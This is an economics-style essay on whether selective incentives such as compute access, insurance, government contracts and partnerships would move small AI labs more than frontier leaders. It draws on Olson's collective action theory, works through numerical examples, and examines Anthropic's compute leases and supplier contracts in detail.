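# Why selective incentives bind marginal AI labs more than frontier leaders

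## What is a selective incentive, and which ones could AI labs be offered?

A selective incentive is a reward or penalty that a group member receives depending on whether they contribute to the group's shared goal. The term comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest so often fail to act on it. The companies that build general-purpose AI models, or labs, have this kind of problem. Many of their executives and staff say the industry should move more carefully, but each company has commercial reasons not to go first. Some proposals would reward labs that follow a shared safety rule with computing power, insurance, government business or partners that other labs would not get. One objection is that these rewards would mostly influence small and new labs, because the leading ones can do without them.

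### Why safety is partly a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, defines a public good as one that is available to everyone and that one party can use without leaving less for others. Economists sort goods by these two properties. An oil reserve has neither, because its owner can keep others out and a barrel burned is gone. An academic journal has only the second, because its publisher can keep non-subscribers out but one reader takes nothing from the next. Fish in the ocean have only the first, because nobody can easily fence them off but each catch leaves fewer. A stable climate has both properties, and so does a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, which protects a lab that did nothing to reduce the risk as well as it protects a lab that held back a model for six months.

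The burden of holding back, however, falls on the lab that does it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes how careful development burdens a company. The company pays for testing and for research into social effects. It may have to limit a product's performance or give up a lucrative product altogether. It also loses time, which hurts it if the first company to market gets the customers and the scarce hardware and talent. From here on, restraint means giving up speed or capability for safety, for example by delaying a training run or a release, so filling in a safety form doesn't count. Free-riding means enjoying the lower risk while leaving the restraint to others.

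Safety is only partly a public good, because the company that pays for it gets some of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to firms, which bear costs when the AI misbehaves. In the model, the provider can charge those firms more for a safer product, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment in safety. The model leaves out catastrophic risk, where the market reward for safety is likely to be weakest. A lab may lose a customer if its coding assistant deletes that customer's files, but if an attacker uses the lab's AI to build a weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the lab.

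Competition makes the shortfall worse. If one lab cuts its safety work to go faster, its rivals become less likely to finish first, which gives them a reason to cut too. The labs can end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues expect this race to the bottom to be harder to stop when the front-runners are close together.

People inside the labs describe their position similarly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace on September 12, even at a cost.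 Three days later, Martin judged in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), unilaterally committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He did not commit it to slowing down alone, writing that common limits on the rate of progress need coordination across the industry and help from governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same position in the prospectus for the company's share sale. A lab can let inspectors in without falling behind its competitors, which is presumably why Anthropic could commit to outside access alone but not to slowing down. Free-riding does not fully explain how labs behave, however. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026),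 Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He is describing his own company, but if his account is even partly right, some labs exercise some restraint without any outside reward.

### Olson's answer

Olson held that a shared interest is not enough to make a group act, and that the temptation to free-ride grows with the size of the group. Groups that succeed often give people a private reason to contribute. When a trade union wins a pay rise, for example, everyone in the factory gets it, including those who never paid dues. If the union only bargained over pay, a worker could sensibly stay out. So the union also offers legal help or accident insurance to members alone, and a worker who thinks his own small contribution won't affect the bargaining may still join for the insurance. Penalties can also give people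 a reason to join, as when only union members may hold a job.

The insurance here is an excludable benefit, meaning one that its provider can withhold from those who do not meet its conditions. The provider gets only the behavior it makes a condition, which for the union is paying dues. If AI labs must publish a safety plan to receive a benefit, they will publish safety plans, but they will show restraint only if restraint is the condition and somebody can check it.

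A small piece of game theory makes the mechanism more exact. Askell and colleagues consider two companies, each of which can cooperate (develop responsibly) or defect. Cooperating here does not mean ceasing to compete. Let *p* be the probability, in the first company's eyes, that its rival will cooperate. Its payoffs are *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Cooperation is then rational for it when

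p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

A lab is more likely to cooperate when it has more trust that its rival will cooperate (a higher *p*), gains more from joint cooperation, loses less from cooperating alone, gains less from exploiting a cooperative rival, or faces a worse outcome if both defect.

Suppose *a* is 6, *b* is 1, *c* is 8 and *d* is 3. Both companies would rather have 6 each than 3 each, but both defect because defecting earns each of them 2 more whatever the other does. Now suppose an outsider introduces a selective incentive by giving a reward *s* to any company that cooperates. This adds *s* to both *a* and *b*, so once *s* exceeds 2, cooperating is the better choice even for a company that doesn't trust its rival. A penalty of the same size on defectors would have the same effect by lowering *c* and *d*. The effect of a reward depends on its value to the company that receives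 it, which may differ between a large lab and a small one.

### Four benefits a lab could lose

Askell and colleagues already considered rewards of this kind. Their list of possible incentives ranges from praise and criticism to legal penalties, and includes early access to the newest generation of computing power, an incentive specific to the AI industry.

Computing power, or compute, mostly means specialised chips in large data centres. Chip makers and cloud companies control the supply, and governments control exports. A supplier could refuse a lab's order or move it down the queue, and a government could require a licence for the largest clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that access to large-scale AI computing should depend on following a common set of rules agreed by democratic nations.

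Insurers can refuse to cover a lab, charge it more, or exclude AI-related harms from its policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' pending requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier AI companies, in public purchasing, to have explicit cover for AI risks. For losses too large for any private insurer, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state provide cover and require every developer to take part. No lab could lose its cover under that plan, so the selective incentive would be the fee, which the state would set for each developer based on a survey of experts about how risky that developer is.

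Government contracts are the simplest of the four incentives to withhold, because the buyer and the rule-maker can be the same body. An agency can write a safety condition into a tender and reject bidders who fail it. Brundage and colleagues want audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest for uses such as health and defence. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* would add tax credits, and recommends the combination partly because it would not slow development. That may well help such a bill pass, but it also means the scheme would pay for safety work and not for slower development.

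A government will not necessarily use its purchasing power to promote safety. Early in 2026 President Donald Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He complained, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, that the company had tried to hold the Department of War to its terms of service. A government can withdraw its business abruptly, and in this case it did so because a lab had insisted on limits.

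Partners and customers are a looser category that no single party controls. It includes the businesses that buy access to models, the investors and cloud companies that back the labs, the researchers whom every lab wants to hire, and the other labs. Each can withdraw independently. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice decided their choice, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Labs could also exclude a careless rival from joint safety work. Lawfare notes that every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary industry body. Competition law limits how much further labs could go, since the authorities treat agreements between competitors with suspicion, and a separate Lawfare article says that even the prospect of an investigation can deter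 a cautious company.

### Leaders and marginal labs

A frontier leader is one of the few companies with the strongest models and the most money and compute. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify. Meta and xAI have similar budgets, but whether they count depends on how much weight one gives to their models' rankings. A marginal lab is a smaller or newer developer that trails the leaders in resources and usually in capability. Examples are Mistral, in France, and Thinking Machines, an American start-up whose chief scientist, John Schulman, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

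Anthropic operates on a far larger scale than Mistral. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and compute commitments of $895.4 billion. Those commitments run over many years, and AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts the part due within twelve months at $69.8 billion. In September, Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026) called this Europe's largest equity round in technology, but the money would cover well under a tenth of the compute commitments Anthropic has due within twelve months. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round, so Mistral already has a public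 backer.

Money and capability do not always go together. Brundage and colleagues call a system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, whatever the company's size. A developer such as DeepSeek in China could meet that standard with a fraction of a leading lab's budget. A benefit that influenced only such labs would still affect some very capable models.

### The argument in steps

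An incentive binds a lab when the lab would behave differently without it.

1. Frontier leaders own the compute they need.
2. They can insure themselves, that is, meet their losses from their own funds.
3. They need government contracts less than other labs do.
4. They also need partners and customers less.
5. A lab that can do without a benefit has little reason to change its behaviour to keep it.
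6. Excludable benefits therefore bind marginal labs most.
7. Restraint matters most at the frontier, where the leaders build the strongest models.
8. Selective incentives therefore do little for restraint at the frontier.

No single author seems to have combined these ideas. Olson supplied the idea of selective incentives. Askell and colleagues applied the theory of collective action to AI companies and suggested rewards, but they did not argue that these would work better on small developers than on large ones. Proposals to use insurance, procurement and control of compute come from separate literatures.

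Each of the four claims about what leaders need is empirical and could be false even if the others are true. Anthropic's enormous compute commitments already fit poorly with the claim about ownership. There is also a gap in the reasoning between steps 6 and 8, because a benefit that binds marginal labs *most* may still bind leaders significantly. A leader might need a cloud supplier much less than a start-up does, but still enough to delay a release when the supplier insists.

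## Why would the same benefit move a small lab more than a large one?

Whether a leader would delay a release to keep a supplier depends on what it would lose by refusing and on what the delay would cost. A lab accepts the conditions attached to a benefit when

B − O + G ≥ C.

*B* is what the benefit is worth to the lab, in dollars. *O* is its outside option, the best it can get if it refuses the conditions. If a lab could replace discounted computing power at a slightly higher price, *O* is nearly as large as *B* and the threat of losing the discount is weak. *G* is the lab's own share of the public good, meaning what it gains from the fall in risk that its own compliance causes. *G* excludes the fall in risk that other labs cause, because the lab benefits from that whether or not it complies. *C* is the cost of complying.

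The two-company game with payoffs of 6, 1, 8 and 3 is a simple case of this. Defecting earned each company 2 more than cooperating, which corresponds to *C* − *G*. The reward *s* that an outsider had to offer corresponds to *B* − *O*.

A lab can accept the conditions without the incentive binding it. If *G* alone covers *C*, the lab would comply without the benefit, so receiving it doesn't change the lab's behaviour. The incentive binds only when *C* is larger than *G* but no larger than *B* − *O* + *G*. The number of labs that join a scheme can therefore overstate how much behaviour the scheme has changed.

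### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A small lab has annual revenue of $200 million and is valued at $4 billion, while a large lab has annual revenue of $50 billion and is valued at $1 trillion. A government offers each lab the same package of reserved computing time, insurance cover and the right to bid for certain contracts, which would be worth $100 million to either lab. If they refused, the small lab could replace only $40 million of that value elsewhere, because cloud companies and insurers offer it poor terms, while the large lab could replace $80 million.

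Suppose first that the condition is paperwork: a published safety plan and a yearly outside audit. This costs each lab $4 million, plus 0.01% of its revenue for keeping records on its products. The total is about $4 million for the small lab and $9 million for the large one. Paperwork hardly changes the risk of a catastrophe, so *G* is roughly zero. Both labs accept.

Now suppose the condition is to hold back the next model for three months. Each lab loses a fifth of a quarter's sales, which is $10 million for the small lab and $2.5 billion for the large one. The large lab also loses $1.5 billion because some customers leave for a rival that has caught up. The small lab has no lead, so it avoids this loss. The large lab believes its delay would lower the chance of a disaster that destroys the company by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion to it. The small lab's delay lowers that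 chance by only 0.001 percentage points, which is worth $40,000 to a company of its value.

| In $ millions | Small lab | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | 200 | 50,000 |
| Benefit (*B*) | 100 | 100 |
| Outside option (*O*) | 40 | 80 |
| Net benefit (*B* − *O*) | 60 | 20 |
| Cost of paperwork | 4 | 9 |
| Accepts paperwork? | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of a three-month delay | 10 | 4,000 |
| Own share of the public good from the delay (*G*) | 0.04 | 1,000 |
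| Accepts the delay? | Yes | No |

To make the large lab delay, the government would have to offer a net benefit of $3 billion, which is 150 times what the package provides. The large lab would refuse even if it had no outside option, since the whole package is worth only $100 million to it, far less than the delay would cost. So for a package of this size, it doesn't matter whether leaders can find substitutes.

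The large lab's estimate of how much its delay would reduce the danger affects its decision far more than the package does. If it thought its delay would cut the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.1, *G* would be $4 billion and it would delay without any reward. With the package, it would delay at 0.398 points, so the package changes its decision only if its estimate falls between 0.398 and 0.4.

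The small lab may refuse the deal despite the gain shown in the table. Many start-ups spend more than they earn and must raise new money every year or two, often on the strength of their next model. A three-month delay could leave such a company without cash. If the delay raised the small lab's chance of failing by more than about 1.25 percentage points, the expected loss would exceed the $50 million it gains from the deal, and it would refuse too. Providing cash or computing time during the delay would reduce this problem.

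### How costs change with size

Fixed costs are about the same for every lab, so they take up a larger share of a small lab's revenue. Writing a safety plan takes about as many lawyers and engineers for a product with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. In the example, the fixed cost of $4 million is 2 percent of the small lab's revenue and 0.008 percent of the large lab's.

Some costs rise in proportion to a lab's size, so they take a similar share of revenue from every lab. If a rule requires labs to screen every user's request for signs of misuse, a lab with ten times the traffic pays about ten times as much. The cost of a rule requiring labs to spend a given share of their computing power on safety research also scales with size.

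The cost of delay grows with revenue too, but it also depends on the lab's lead. A company with the best model can charge more and attract customers who want the best one, and it loses part of that advantage when a rival catches up. The lead may well be worth more than the sales lost to the delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a calibrated model in which what it calls the takeoff period lasts 69 months if the labs follow a common rule and 18 months if three of them race. That haste comes partly from the contest for the prize and partly from impatience and the labs' disregard for the risk they impose on each other.

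Some algebra shows how the kind of cost determines which labs accept. Leave out *G* and the value of a lead for the moment. Let *S* be the net benefit *B* − *O*, *R* a lab's annual revenue, *F* the fixed cost, and *k* the other costs as a fraction of revenue. If *S* is the same for every lab, a lab accepts when *S* ≥ *F* + *kR*, or

R ≤ (S − F) / k.

Only labs up to a certain size therefore accept. If *S* is $60 million, and *F* is $4 million and *k* is 0.0001 for the paperwork, every lab with revenue up to $560 billion accepts it. That is well above what any lab earns from AI, so the whole industry does the paperwork. For the three-month delay, *F* is zero and *k* is 0.05, since a fifth of a quarter's sales is a twentieth of a year's. Only labs with revenue up to $1.2 billion accept the delay in return for the same package.

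The result for paperwork reverses if the benefit grows with size. An approval that reassures corporate customers, for example, is worth more to a lab that has more of them. Suppose the net benefit is a fraction *b* of revenue. Then a lab accepts when *bR* ≥ *F* + *kR*, and as long as *b* is larger than *k* this becomes

R ≥ F / (b − k).

If *b* is half a percent, labs with revenue below about $816 million would now decline the paperwork. The small lab would pay $4 million for a benefit worth $1 million, while the large lab would pay $9 million for one worth $250 million. A scheme like this would leave out the small labs and either bind the leaders or reward them for documents they already publish.

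No lab of any size would accept a delay that costs 5 percent of revenue in return for a benefit worth half a percent. If the benefit were worth more than 5 percent, labs of every size would accept, except those with a valuable lead. The claim that selective incentives move small labs more is therefore strong when the condition is delay and the benefit is a fixed sum. It is weak when the condition is paperwork, and false for paperwork if the benefit grows with the lab's size.

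### Two meanings of "marginal"

Economists call a buyer marginal if a small change in price would change the buyer's decision, such as a concertgoer who would stay home if the ticket cost a dollar more. In this sense, incentives move marginal labs most by definition, since a lab that an incentive does not move is not marginal. For a three-month delay and a net benefit of $60 million, the marginal lab has revenue of about $1.2 billion. A much smaller lab would accept the delay for less, while the leader would require a much larger benefit.

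The claim would be circular if "marginal" meant "more responsive to incentives", so here it means small or behind. Those two features affect different parts of the inequality. A lab's money mostly determines its outside option, because a rich company can buy substitutes, wait for a better offer or cover its own losses, while its position in the race mostly determines how much it loses by delaying.

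Without figures, we can use the inequality to tell which of two labs an incentive would move more only when one has both better outside options and a more valuable position than the other. We would need figures for both labs to compare a rich company with weaker models, as some would describe Meta or xAI, with a small developer whose models are close to the best. The rich company has better outside options but no lead to give up, while the small developer has a valuable position.

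### Would a leader pay for safety alone?

A leader might also show restraint without any reward, because it gains so much from the lower risk. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it even if that member has to pay the whole cost. He gave the example of property owners who want a tax cut, which saves the owner of vast estates more than the owner of a cottage. If lobbying costs $50,000 and the cut would save the estate owner $80,000 a year, the estate owner pays for the lobbying and the cottage owners get their tax cut free. This is the case where *G* is at least as large as *C* in the inequality above.

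Olson thought selective incentives were indispensable only in what he called latent groups, which are so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. The leading AI labs are few and follow each other's releases closely. If none of them would exercise restraint alone, they form what he called an intermediate group. Such a group needs some coordination to obtain a public good, and Olson thought it might or might not obtain it. His theory therefore leaves open the possibility of restraint among the leaders without outside rewards.

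Olson expected a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small" in small groups of unequal members. By "exploitation" he meant, without moral judgement, that the largest member carries more than its share of the cost. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face a common enemy. Alone, each would buy defence until one more unit was no longer worth its price, and Big Atlantis would buy more. As allies, each is also protected by the other's forces. If both kept their old armies, they would have more defence than either wants to pay for, so both cut back. Little Atlantis then gets all the defence it wants for free, while Big Atlantis still wants more. In the simplest version of the model, Big Atlantis pays for everything.

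Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea with 1964 data on the 14 NATO countries that had armed forces budgets. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share of national income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be an exact match between the two orderings. The United States spent 9 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The correlation is moderate and based on few countries. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which the economists cited as an example of how a country may enlarge its forces for private reasons unrelated to the alliance.

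Applied to AI, the exploitation thesis predicts that leaders provide most of the safety while smaller labs free-ride. Selective incentives would again move small labs more, but for a different reason. In the worked example, the large lab ignores the package and does not delay, because it would lose too much by delaying. In a privileged group, it ignores the package because it was going to delay anyway. Excludable benefits do not bind the leader in either case, but only the first case is bad for safety.

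The thesis fits delay poorly because delay usually costs a leading lab more than a small one. In the Atlantis model, a unit of defence costs both countries the same. Olson and Zeckhauser considered unequal costs but saw no reason why a country's costs should vary systematically with how much it values the alliance's forces. AI labs' costs do have a reason to vary this way, because the lab with the most to lose in a catastrophe is usually also the one with the most revenue and the longest lead, so each month of delay costs it the most. In the worked example, an equal fall in the chance of disaster would be worth 250 times as much to the large lab as to the small one, but the delay would cost the large lab 400 times as much. The large lab comes closer to delaying unprompted only because its own delay is assumed to reduce the risk a hundred times more.

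Labs, unlike allies, are also rivals. American tanks in Germany take nothing from Belgium, and an alliance normally welcomes new members. Olson contrasted such groups with firms that hold back output to keep up a price, where a firm outside the agreement can expand and take the gains. These agreements usually need every firm to take part, so any holdout has great bargaining power. Safety research resembles the alliance, since other labs can still use a method that one lab publishes. Delay is closer to the price agreement, because customers can go to a lab that did not wait.

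Anthropic's record fits this division. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The earlier policy committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026, and that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic argued a pause by a single lab would mainly change who leads. If rivals would take the paused lab's place, its delay barely lowers the risk, so *G* is small however much the company fears a catastrophe.

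Anthropic has kept safety measures that are less burdensome than delay. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy retained the company's existing safeguards and added regular reports on overall risk. The policy also commits Anthropic to matching a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. Anthropic later made another of these less burdensome commitments, to outside evaluators, without waiting for rivals. Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and he welcomes this kind of free-riding. The leading labs therefore look somewhat like a privileged group for research and disclosure but mostly not for delay, although Amodei's statement that Anthropic has given up parts of its lead is some evidence to the contrary.

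*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two AI companies that would both lose their profits in a disaster, the risk of which rises as the best model gets further ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, the follower races whenever it is behind, while the leader may slow down or pause until the follower draws level. The leader then carries the burden, which is exploitation of the great by the small in Olson's sense. At moderate levels of risk, however, whether the leader benefits from slowing down depends on what the follower would do after catching up. In one numerical case, a leader that slows down against a rival that will never stop racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it makes racing the better choice for that leader. If the follower would also slow down after catching up, the leader gains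 lasting safety, which outweighs the lost lead.

Leaders can also have private reasons to favour restraint. Critics of the exploitation thesis, as E-International Relations summarises them, point out that large allies benefit from their extra spending, including through a stronger position over the other members and forces they can use for their own purposes. Karpf (2026) similarly notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is calling for a slowdown while his company is winning the race. If every lab slowed down, Anthropic could keep its lead, a private gain on top of the public one. Slowing down alone would shrink that lead, so this motive gives Anthropic a reason to support a common rule but not to act unilaterally.

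### Clubs, and benefits that grow with the lab

Many of the rewards in a selective incentive scheme are club goods, which members of a group share and can withhold from everyone else, unlike the safety the rewards are meant to produce. James Buchanan introduced the idea in "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965), and the standard example is a shared swimming pool. More members lower the cost for each, but a larger pool costs more to build and maintain (Essential Scholars, 2023). Beyond some point, a new member's share of the cost no longer makes up for the added crowding. The best pool size and the best number of members depend on each other, so Buchanan worked them out together.

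A lab that can build its own large computing cluster may have little reason to join a shared one. Suppose a government builds a cluster with 10,000 chips, and twenty small labs join and get 500 each. A leader that already uses 500,000 chips would add only 2 percent to its supply even if it took over the entire cluster. The small labs would also have good reason to keep the leader out, because it could use up their share. Sharing information is different, because a warning about a new attack is as useful to the twentieth lab that reads it as to the first.

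A club can offer its members different terms. According to *Retrospectives*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Buchanan saw clubs as a way to charge individual prices, so that each person pays exactly what he wants to pay. A scheme for AI labs could likewise fit the benefit to the lab. This would remove the main reason the large lab refused to delay in the worked example, which was that a $100 million package was too small for a $50 billion company.

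Once the benefit is large enough, the lab's decision depends on how much of it the lab could get elsewhere. Suppose that a single supplier provides computing power worth $10 billion to the large lab and will cut it off unless the lab delays its next model by three months. The delay still costs the lab $4 billion, and the lab still gains $1 billion from the lower risk, so it will delay if refusing would cost it at least $3 billion. It therefore delays unless it can replace more than $7 billion worth of the computing power elsewhere.

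## Do the leading labs own their compute?

A lab that owns its data centres can't be cut off by a cloud supplier. Google is close to that position, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. The claim that frontier leaders own the compute they need is therefore false for two of the three companies that most clearly lead. OpenAI and Anthropic's dependence on suppliers helps safety only if a supplier is able and willing to make a delay a condition of continued supply.

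### The owners

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and has used them since 2015. It runs them mostly in data centres it built for itself, so no cloud company could stop it from training a model. In February 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year. Google also sells capacity to competitors, including Anthropic.

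Meta told investors in January 2026 to expect $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending, but it doesn't own all the computing capacity it uses. In October 2025 it put Hyperion, a giant data centre project in Louisiana, into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent, and Meta rents the site back. Meta also buys extra capacity from cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Losing one of these contracts would slow Meta down, but the company would still have most of its chips.

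Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, owns so many chips that it rents some to a rival, Anthropic. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX described training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of its two big data centres, while selling Anthropic capacity at both. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the capacity in the June version of the deal at about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Musk posted that SpaceX had asked for a short contract because "we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

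### The tenants

OpenAI still mainly rents its compute, though it depends less on any one supplier than it once did on Microsoft. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025, and then kept a right of first refusal on new capacity until October of that year. Microsoft gave up that right in a deal under which OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI also rents from Oracle, including at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe built. In February 2026, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon. It is also designing a chip with Broadcom, which will give it more control over its hardware but not ownership of the buildings.

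According to the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 and amended three times in November, the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Alphabet planned to spend more than that on an average day of the same year. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. Global Data Center Hub (2026) compared the spending with the leases in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

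A November 10 amendment raised Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations to $900.9 billion, from $895.4 billion a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30. Anthropic expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

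Four suppliers account for much of this. The table combines the amended minimums from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) with the SpaceX terms that Cape Fear Advisors compiled.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
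| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above for Microsoft, and Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another |

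The first three are take-or-pay contracts, which means the buyer owes a minimum even if it doesn't use what it ordered. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference.

Anthropic plans to rely less on the three big cloud companies, which also compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the plan, which the company calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips and has sole use of the sites. Anthropic commits to the buildings first and to most of the chips later, once it knows what it needs. The first site opened in 2026.

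Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic still leases its compute. Forlini put the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and is also its largest source of supplier finance. Separately, a company set up for the purpose bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reported that the purchasing company carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic is moving from a few powerful landlords to a larger group of landlords, lenders and chip owners. Each has less influence over Anthropic, but more of them have to meet their obligations for the capacity to arrive.

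### What a landlord can threaten

A supplier's threat to withhold compute is weak when it has already delivered the capacity under a take-or-pay contract. Suppose Amazon threatened to switch off Anthropic's servers unless the company held back its next model for three months. Cloud suppliers normally reserve the right to suspend customers who don't pay or who break acceptable-use rules, but refusing to delay a model is neither. Amazon would probably breach the contract by withholding the servers, and an unremedied breach would free Anthropic from the $110 billion commitment that otherwise keeps it from leaving.

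The SpaceX agreements offer no such protection after the first months of 2027. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, while its entire bill for compute and infrastructure averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter. This comparison overstates SpaceX's share of the chips, since short-term capacity costs more. According to Rijo, Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of such capacity and to charges for a donation programme. Anthropic bought this capacity despite its price, which suggests that it had no cheaper option.

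By a rough calculation, this threat could be large enough to matter. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, three months of SpaceX capacity, which costs $9.3 billion, would support about $16 billion of revenue. Losing that capacity would leave Anthropic about $6.7 billion worse off after the saving in rent. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost a fifth of a quarter's sales, which for Anthropic would be about $3.4 billion, plus whatever it lost to rivals that caught up. Anthropic would do better to accept the delay if it lost less than $3.3 billion to rivals and could not replace any of the SpaceX capacity.

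The estimate overstates SpaceX's leverage in some respects. Anthropic uses part of its compute for research, which brings in no immediate revenue, and it would pause its least valuable work first. It would also have 90 days to look for substitutes. But the shortage could last well beyond a quarter, because Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.

SpaceX might lose little by carrying out the threat. In June it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or SpaceX could use the chips for its own models. But it had a legal reason to play down its dependence, since companies generally have to publish contracts on which their business substantially depends. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors noted a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was the unnamed customer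 behind 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Replacing a customer of that size could take a while, even in a compute shortage.

Suppliers have more leverage over capacity that Anthropic has not yet secured. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of the commitments in the November 2 filing carry termination rights or depend on unmet conditions, such as finding finance or a site. One contract with the cloud company Lambda includes a $34.9 billion commitment that ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027, so a problem with these projects would affect its 2028 models more than its 2027 models.

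Anthropic also keeps buying more compute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes the SpaceX deal as it stood in May. By October, the deal's maximum value had almost tripled. New and amended agreements added about $245 billion of minimum obligations in the four months after June. A supplier could attach a safety condition to any such expansion without breaking an existing promise. Anthropic could then turn to another supplier, which is easier because its software already runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but in a shortage the other suppliers may have no compute to sell.

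Money alone would not solve this quickly. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion before fees, most of it for the company. Together these sums are about three times what it owes suppliers over the following year. Anthropic could afford many chips and buildings, but would have to wait for them like everyone else. Its wealth therefore improves its outside option much more over several years than over several months.

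### Would a supplier ask for safety?

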